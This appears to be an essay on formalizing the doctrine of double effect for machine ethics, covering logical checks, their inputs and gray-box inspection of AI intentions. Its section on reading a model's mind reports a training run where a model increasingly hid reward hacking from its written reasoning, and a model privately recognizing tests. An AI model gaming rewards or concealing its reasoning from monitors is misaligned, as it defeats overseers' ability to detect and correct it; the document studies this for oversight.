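In the seeming-dead program, X is the event of the bombs hitting the civilians. Without it, the war wouldn't have ended and the civilians wouldn't have died, so the raid is direct agency even though the deaths didn't help end the war. In the tactical bombing program, the only event that involves the civilians is their death, which isn't a means, so that raid is indirect. The rule also classifies the footbridge push as direct when the collision and the death are separate events.

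Quinn allows some direct agency but requires a stronger justification for it than for indirect agency. In a formula like F2, this would mean a higher γ for direct agency.

The modeller also has to state which events involve whom. In Lewis's case, Quinn counts exploding bombs over people as involving those people. Fischer and colleagues change the case so that an optical illusion convinces the leaders. The plane produces the illusion on its final approach, and the bombs then drop automatically. The illusion doesn't involve the civilians, so the raid seems to become indirect, though it is hardly less objectionable.

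The rule also covers cases it shouldn't. McMahan imagines asking a wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and roll up the car windows, and lightning kills him while he is out there. The uncle's trip to the car meets all three of the rule's conditions, since it involves him, serves the purpose of the request and leads to his death. The ambulance driver case meets them too.

Quinn's remedy is to count only acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. This excludes both the errand and the ambulance trip. But McMahan supposes that the nephew wants his inheritance and sends his uncle out in the hope that lightning will strike him. Sending him out still violates no right, so the restricted doctrine does not prohibit it. A program would also need a list of everyone's rights, which would already contain much of the moral judgment the doctrine was supposed to provide.

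### The man in the library

Fischer and colleagues argue that the problem of closeness returns even when the agent does violate a right. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library but would feel awkward with Sam there. He lies to Sam about music at a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing along the route. Sam drives off and a drunk driver kills him. Jack behaves appallingly, but Sam's death looks like a side effect. Yet it counts as direct agency on Quinn's account, because Jack sent Sam on the drive to get him out of the library.

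We could tighten the third condition, so that the harm must come from exactly the aspect of the event that helped Jack. All Jack needed was for Sam to be out of the library, and that didn't kill him. But all the terror bomber needed was for the civilians to seem dead, and that didn't kill them either. The two cases have the same structure:

| Place in the causal rules | Terror raid | Jack's lie |
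|---|---|---|
| Action | The bomber flies the raid | Jack lies to Sam |
| First effect | Bombs hit the civilians | Sam drives to the coffeehouse |
| Side branch from the first effect | The civilians die | Sam dies |
| Next step toward the goal | The civilians seem dead | Sam is out of the library |
| Next step | The enemy feels terror | Mary is alone |
| Goal | The war ends | Jack asks Mary out |

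No rule that uses only the causal arrows can distinguish these cases, but the deletion test can, because it also uses names. If the axioms say that Jack asks Mary out whenever nobody else is there, the goal is still achieved after deleting Sam, but not after deleting the civilians. However, similar reasoning excused the defender who chose to kill his attacker, since he would also have been better off if his victim had never existed.

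Another of their objections matters less for a program that checks plans in advance. In their example, we send Mary to put some valuable books in a steel case, knowing that a bomb beside them will probably kill her. She forgets her instructions and carries the bomb away from the books, and it explodes and kills her. On Quinn's wording, her mistake makes our agency indirect, because what we intended for her never happened. A program that evaluated the plan before she left would not take her mistake into account.

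### What the agent believes will follow

In McMahan's own version, an act counts as direct agency if the agent intends some effect on a person and believes that this effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause significant harm or make it very likely. An act also counts if the intended effect is harmful in itself, or under another description the agent recognizes.

DCEC's operators for belief and intention could express most of this, but the modeller would have to list the steps the agent intends as well as the goal. The terror bomber intends the bombs to land on people and knows that this will kill them. The nephew who hopes for lightning intends to expose his uncle to danger, which McMahan counts as bad in itself. The nephew who only wants the windows closed does not intend to expose him to danger. Jack still counts as a direct agent because he intends Sam to make a drive that he expects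 will kill Sam.

The rule also covers summoning someone for jury duty, which restricts their freedom. McMahan therefore adds "nullifiers", facts that cancel the usual objection to direct agency. They include the victim's consent, guilt, and duty to do what the agent intends. Using the flame-thrower is direct agency on this account, but the defender may use it because the attacker is guilty.

A program would need an exception for each nullifier. In the ambulance case, sending the driver isn't direct agency if the dispatcher thinks the road carries only a small risk, but it is if he knows the trip will seriously injure her. In the second situation, the program would also need information about whether she agreed to go.

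## What can such a system verify, and what must it be told?

Consent is one more thing that somebody has to tell the program, along with the causes, the values and the intentions. When a check succeeds, it shows that *if* all these inputs are right, the act meets the conditions somebody wrote down. For the switch case in DCEC, the full result would read roughly like this:

Throwing the switch meets F1 to F4, given 39 axioms about the trolley and the people, a value of −1 for each death, a threshold of 0.5, a chosen horizon, and an agent who intends to save P1 and P2.

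The proof doesn't show that the axioms are true, that −1 is the right value for a death, or that F1 to F4 are a good version of the doctrine. But anyone who rejects the verdict has to reject at least one of the inputs or conditions, and can identify which.

The result also covers only one action, by one agent, at one moment, in one situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state a stronger claim, that everything an agent does in a given situation complies at every moment. Their formula ranges over every type of action, whether or not the agent performs it, so the man on the footbridge would fail merely because pushing is a possible action. Adding the condition "if the agent does it" would fix this.

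A still stronger claim would be that a robot respects double effect in every situation. This version of DCEC can't express that claim, because it can't quantify over all formulas.

### Who supplies what

| System | What the modeller supplies | What the computer works out |
|---|---|---|
| ACORDA | Rules for each case, the number of deaths, and a label for each killing as intentional or not | Which options survive the ban, and which one to choose |
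| Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test | Causal rules, the harm and the goal | Whether reaching the goal depended on the harm |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's DCEC model | Axioms, the agent's duty, grades for acts, values, a threshold and a horizon | The agent's intention, the course of events, and whether a harm is a means |
| Berreby and colleagues' program | What each event needs and does, and what people have a right to | Which events lead to or prevent which others |
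| Bonnemains and colleagues' model | Which facts lead to which, grades for decisions, and what is proportionate | Whether the conditions hold |
| HERA | Equations, utilities, and the consequences the agent intends | What the action causes, and which harms are means |
| Lindner and colleagues' plan checker | Actions and their effects, utilities, and the goal | Whether the plan still reaches the goal without a harm |
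| Definitions of intention based on choice | Utilities, beliefs and alternatives | What the agent intends |

The systems differ mostly in where the moral judgment enters. In ACORDA, the programmer directly specifies which killings are intentional. With the counterfactual test, the programmer specifies what causes what, and the test uses this to classify each killing. The definitions based on choice could supply the list of intended consequences that HERA needs, but they require a fuller set of utilities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say in a footnote that learning a utility function may be very hard, and that they assume one exists.

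The choice of horizon can also change a verdict. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine. This is true of F3b and F4, which then have more harms to test, but not always of F2. Suppose an action kills one person at time 6 and saves two people who would otherwise have died at time 12. If we count each death once, the action has a net value of −1 with a horizon of 10 and +1 with a horizon of 12, so it passes F2 only with the longer horizon. If instead the two would have died at time 6 and the action kills someone at time 12, a horizon of 10 leaves the killing out of the calculation.

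In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) tries to do without most of the moral input. Olson's logic encodes Kant's rule that you should act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. In one example, Karli needs money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan with a false promise to repay. The logic models a world where everyone who wants travel money makes such promises. Nobody in that world would believe them, so the promise would no longer get Karli the money. The promise is therefore impermissible under Kant's rule, and the system reaches this result without an axiom that lying is wrong.

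Someone still had to enter Karli's purpose and the fact that people would stop believing such promises. The logic also couldn't replace DCEC as a language for double effect, because it has the kind of rule that DCEC leaves out. Under that rule, anyone who wills something also wills everything it entails, which can include P3's death.

### When a failed search clears the agent

A gap in the inputs affects the conditions differently. F3a requires a proof that the agent intends something good, so if the modeller forgets to include that intention, the act fails. F3b requires that there is no proof of a bad intention, so if the modeller forgets to include the bystander's grudge, the act passes. Running out of time before finding a proof has a similar effect.

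| Condition | If the modeller leaves something out | If the prover runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| F1, lenient version: no proof that the act is forbidden | A missing prohibition lets the act pass | Passes |
| F1, strict version: a proof that the act is not forbidden | A missing permission makes the act fail | Fails |
| F2, enough net value | A missing harm can let it pass, and a missing benefit can make it fail | Fails |
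| F3a, intends a good effect | A missing good intention makes it fail | Fails |
| F3b, intends no bad effect | A missing bad intention lets it pass | Passes |
| F4, harm not a means | A missing threat to the people saved lets it pass | Passes, if "not shown to be a means" counts as "not a means" |

The formula for F4 appears to require the axioms to prove that the harm is *not* a means. But the definition of `▷` covers only proofs that a harm *is* a means, which exist when the axioms left after the deletion prove that the good effect doesn't happen. A program that follows this definition has to conclude that the harm is not a means whenever it fails to find such a proof. A stricter program could require a proof that P1 and P2 would still live without P3, much as the "even if" test does for the bombings.

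More computing time doesn't solve the problem in general, because first-order logic is undecidable. A good prover will eventually find any proof that exists, but if there is none, it may search forever. The verdicts that clear an agent on F3b and the lenient F1 depend on there being no proof.

Govindarajulu and colleagues' published procedure for ShadowProver hides this difficulty by assuming a first-order prover that returns a proof if there is one and otherwise returns "fail". No program can do that for every input, so a real prover has to give up at some point. Its "fail" then means either that there is no proof or that it hasn't found one. In the timings for F4, clearing the switch took about nine times as long as showing that the push uses P3 as a means. This fits the pattern, although two runs are weak evidence.

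The system can also be wrong about conditions that it has to prove, because the event calculus assumes that nothing happens except what the axioms describe. If the modeller forgets a fourth person standing on track 2, the computer can prove that throwing the switch kills only one person.

When a system's model is finite, its checks always end. HERA works with a fixed list of variables, each bombing program contains only a few statements, and a plan has a finite number of effects to remove. Checking a long plan may still take impractically long, and any of these models can be missing facts.

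Missing facts could be handled by reversing the burden of proof. F3b could require a proof that the agent does *not* intend each bad effect, so someone would have to state that the bystander does not intend them before the switch could pass. DDE*, the version that allows self-sacrifice, partly does this for F1 by requiring a prover to establish that the agent *believes* the action is not forbidden. If a modeller forgot to grade pushing, the push would then fail. The drawback is that the agent can wrongly believe that an action is not forbidden.

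Another way is to inspect the rules before running them. Dyoub and Lisi (2025) do this in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* for ethical decision models whose rules use statements that can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. They turn the rules into a diagram called a Petri net and look for structural errors, including contradictions, loops and duplicates. They also look for missing rules, which can leave a condition that nothing satisfies or a conclusion that nothing uses.

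We could try the same inspection on ACORDA's programs. If the programmer had forgotten the footbridge rule that produces the label `i_kill`, the inspection would catch the omission, because the ban on intentional killing would refer to a label that no rule produces. But it would also flag the switch program, which has no such rule because its programmer considered the killing unintentional. The diagram can't show whether a programmer forgot a rule or decided that it didn't apply.

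Dyoub and Lisi report that most work on machine ethics includes either no evaluation or an informal one, and that very few researchers support their claims with a formal proof. Dennis and colleagues are an exception. They rebuilt a robot's "consequence engine", which simulates the outcome of each action before the robot chooses, and verified it with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach. Human experts still write Dyoub and Lisi's own rules by hand.

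### A layer on top of somebody else's system

In the models described so far, the modeller has written everything down. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to add a layer to systems built by other people that would test each action against the doctrine. They compare this layer to software that verifies other software, and say the system underneath could be a planner, a neural network or almost anything else, as long as it exposes enough information.

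Their two self-driving cars show why the information has to include intentions. An inspector who watched both cars hit a dog instead of a person, and who read their utility functions, could not tell them apart, although only the second car intends to kill dogs.

They describe a spectrum of systems. At one end is a black box, which takes in data from its surroundings and produces actions. They say that nobody can verify that a black box complies with the doctrine. An inspector could ask it what it intends, but would then be relying on its honesty. At the other end is a white box, where the inspector can find out exactly what the system intends, believes and knows. Between them is the least that they think an inspector needs, which they call the gray-box requirement. For any system *a* and time *t*, it must be possible to state, where true:

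1. *The system's intentions*, as `I(a, t, φ)` or `¬I(a, t, φ)`.
2. *Prohibitions*, as `¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ)`.

The second formula expresses a permission because it means that the system has no duty to avoid φ. A list of permissions would suit the strict version of F1, and a list of prohibitions the lenient one. The first item is helpful because a system that can also report what it doesn't intend could satisfy a stricter F3b.

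The two items aren't enough to check all of F1 to F4. Checking F2 also requires values, a threshold and a horizon, and checking F4 requires a set of causal facts. A regulator could supply these, but its account of what causes what might then differ from the car's. Such a difference can matter a lot. For example, whether the man with the broken brake used the harm as a means depends on whether we go by his beliefs or by what happened.

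The timing of the check also matters. Suppose the second car reports that it intends the dog to die, so hitting the dog fails F3b. An inspector who discovers this before the car goes on sale can send it back to the manufacturer, but a layer that vetoes the swerve on the road leaves the car to hit the person.

### Planners and reward maximizers

A planner easily meets the gray-box requirement because someone gives it an explicit goal, which the layer can treat as the planner's intention. The same person can also grade the planner's actions.

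Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketch how the layer might work with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model of an agent that can't see the whole state of the world and acts to collect as much reward as it can. The model raises two problems for the layer. The agent's only goal is reward. Each state is also a single unit, so the layer can't separate its good features from its bad ones.

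To solve the second problem, they split each state into variables and give each variable's value its own share of the reward:

`reward(s) = Σ μ(s_i ⇝ v)`

Here `s_i ⇝ v` means that variable `s_i` has the value `v`. If each death is worth −1, the state after throwing the switch has a reward of −1, and the layer can trace all of it to P3's death. One suggested solution to the first problem is for the designer to name one or more goal states for the agent to reach while it collects reward. The layer can then treat these goals as the agent's intentions.

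This second solution doesn't work for the paper's own example, because the second car learned to like killing dogs. Its designer would have specified a goal such as reaching the destination, and the layer would find only that goal, so the car would pass F3b no matter how many dogs it went out of its way to hit.

### Reading a model's mind

Large language models are hard to place on the spectrum from black box to white box. Their developers can inspect every number inside them, but none of those numbers is labelled as an intention, `I(a, t, φ)`. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a checking layer could try to infer their intentions from that text.

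The written reasoning can become less informative during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, in which the training process could see the model's reasoning and put pressure on it. Google measured reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. By the end of the run, terms related to hacking appeared 61% less often, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions had become 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

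A layer that relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed at least one hack in nine at the start of the run and more than one in three at the end. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the rate of mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so developers can avoid this particular cause. The figures come from one small run, but they support Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's worry about relying on a system's own report of its intentions.

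A second concern, independent of training pressure, is that an inspector who reads only a model's words will see less of its thinking as more of that thinking happens internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on tools to examine the internal activity directly.

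*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which trains two copies of a language model together. The first copy turns a list of numbers from the model's internal activity into a description in words, and the second reconstructs the numbers from that description. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

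Training rewards descriptions for helping to recover the numbers but doesn't directly reward them for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Even a reliable description might not be enough to apply double effect. The bystander with the grudge and an ordinary bystander both expect P3 to die, and both may have the death in mind as they throw the switch, so "thinking about P3's death" could accurately describe either. F3b depends on whether the death is one of the agent's reasons for acting. To find out, an inspector could combine these tools with the behavioural test for intention, which makes a result certain and checks whether the agent then acts differently.

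### How sure does the agent have to be?

The 2017 version of DCEC cannot represent uncertainty. In the trolley case, the agent knows that the trolley will kill P3. In a real decision, DDE* depends on whether the agent believes that the net value exceeds γ, and it matters how strong that belief has to be.

In *Strength Factors*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose a scale of five levels, based on the work of the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. They prefer levels to raw probabilities because studies have found that people have trouble understanding probabilities, and because it is hard to put a number on a claim such as "I believe that Jack believes it." The levels are:

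1. *Acceptable*: suspending judgment is not more reasonable than believing.
2. *Some presumption in favour*: believing is more reasonable than believing the opposite.
3. *Beyond reasonable doubt*: believing is more reasonable than suspending judgment.
4. *Evident*: beyond reasonable doubt, and only things that are certain are more reasonable to believe.
5. *Certain*: beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to believe.

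The system decides which of two statements is more reasonable by comparing their probabilities, if it has them. If it has no probabilities but can prove both statements, it picks the one with the easier proof. Otherwise, it picks the one that would need the smaller change to what the agent already accepts.

For example, suppose a detective knows that whoever owned a gun at the time of a murder is the killer, and that Alice owned it earlier. To conclude that Alice did it, the detective only has to assume that she kept the gun. To blame Bob, the detective has to assume that he somehow got it. So there is some presumption that Alice is the killer. If the detective is certain that the gun never changed hands, her guilt is beyond reasonable doubt.

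A conclusion gets the level of its weakest premise, and by default the system doesn't combine beliefs more than two levels apart. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use this limit to handle the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a trillion tickets, an agent is certain (level 5) that some ticket will win, but also believes of each ticket, at level 2, that it will lose. Together, the beliefs about individual tickets give a level 2 belief that *no* ticket will win. This contradicts the belief that some ticket will win, but the two are three levels apart, so the system doesn't combine them.

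This solution conflicts with their definitions. A level 2 belief that no ticket will win means that believing this is more reasonable than believing that some ticket will. But they prove that a belief held at one level is also held at every lower level, so the agent also has a level 2 belief that some ticket will win. Each belief would then have to be more reasonable than the other, which they rule out. And since both beliefs are at level 2, the limit no longer separates them.

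The same reasoning could cause a double effect check to overlook a death. Suppose a plan will kill exactly one of a thousand people, and nobody knows which. For each person, the agent has a presumption that this person will survive. Combined, these beliefs give a presumption that everybody will survive, although the agent is certain that somebody will die. If DDE* accepted level 2 beliefs about net value, the plan could pass as though it were harmless. Ordinary probabilities don't have this problem, because a thousand risks of one in a thousand add up to one expected death.

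Requiring a higher level of belief would help, but the system covers only belief and perception, so it can't yet express the conditions on intention and obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it a work in progress and leave open how to measure the difficulty of a proof or the size of a change.

### An article in a constitution

In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered it an open question whether a machine could learn something as intricate as double effect. A recent experiment included the doctrine in a model's training without using formal logic. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four "constitutions", lists of principles to guide a language model's training. The fifth article of the deontological constitution is the doctrine of double effect. It forbids an agent from ever aiming at harm, whether as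 an end or as a means, but sometimes allows it to cause harm that it merely foresees.

They started with a small model, Mistral 7B, that they had trained only to be helpful. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. For each constitution, they then did the following:

1. They collected the model's answers to harmful requests, such as what time of day would be best for robbing a shop.
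2. A larger model, Hermes 3, criticized each answer in light of the constitution and rewrote it.
3. They trained the small model on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

They also trained narrower versions, each on 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Every version became much safer, including on kinds of request its training had left out. Even the worst narrow version gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

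Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether the models had also learned the ethical theories behind their constitutions. They asked the models for their views on 360 statements of moral belief and used Claude to judge whether each answer agreed or disagreed with the statement. The deontological models agreed strongly with deontological statements and scored lowest on utilitarian ones.

None of this shows that the article on double effect made any difference, because it is one of ten and a model can refuse to help with a robbery without distinguishing means from side effects. A better test would be to train one model with the article and another without it, then give both models pairs of cases such as Ned's and Oscar's, in which the man on the side track either slows the train or is merely in the way.

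The article also omits most of what the formal versions had to specify. It doesn't define a means or state when a foreseen harm is acceptable, so it has no counterpart to F2. Hermes 3 had to fill these gaps whenever it rewrote an answer, and nobody can look up the definition it used. A proof in DCEC holds for every case that fits its axioms, and when an act fails, the prover can report which condition it failed. Training only changes how a model tends to answer, which researchers can then measure on a sample of questions. But the trained model will respond to any story, and nobody has to write 39 axioms first.

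A developer could try to get both advantages by having a language model translate a story into axioms and a prover check the result. The proof would cover everything except the translation. In the terror bombing case, the language model would have to choose between `sem ← civ` and `sem ← kic` as the reason the civilians seem dead. The story fits both rules, and the choice determines whether the raid passes the counterfactual test.
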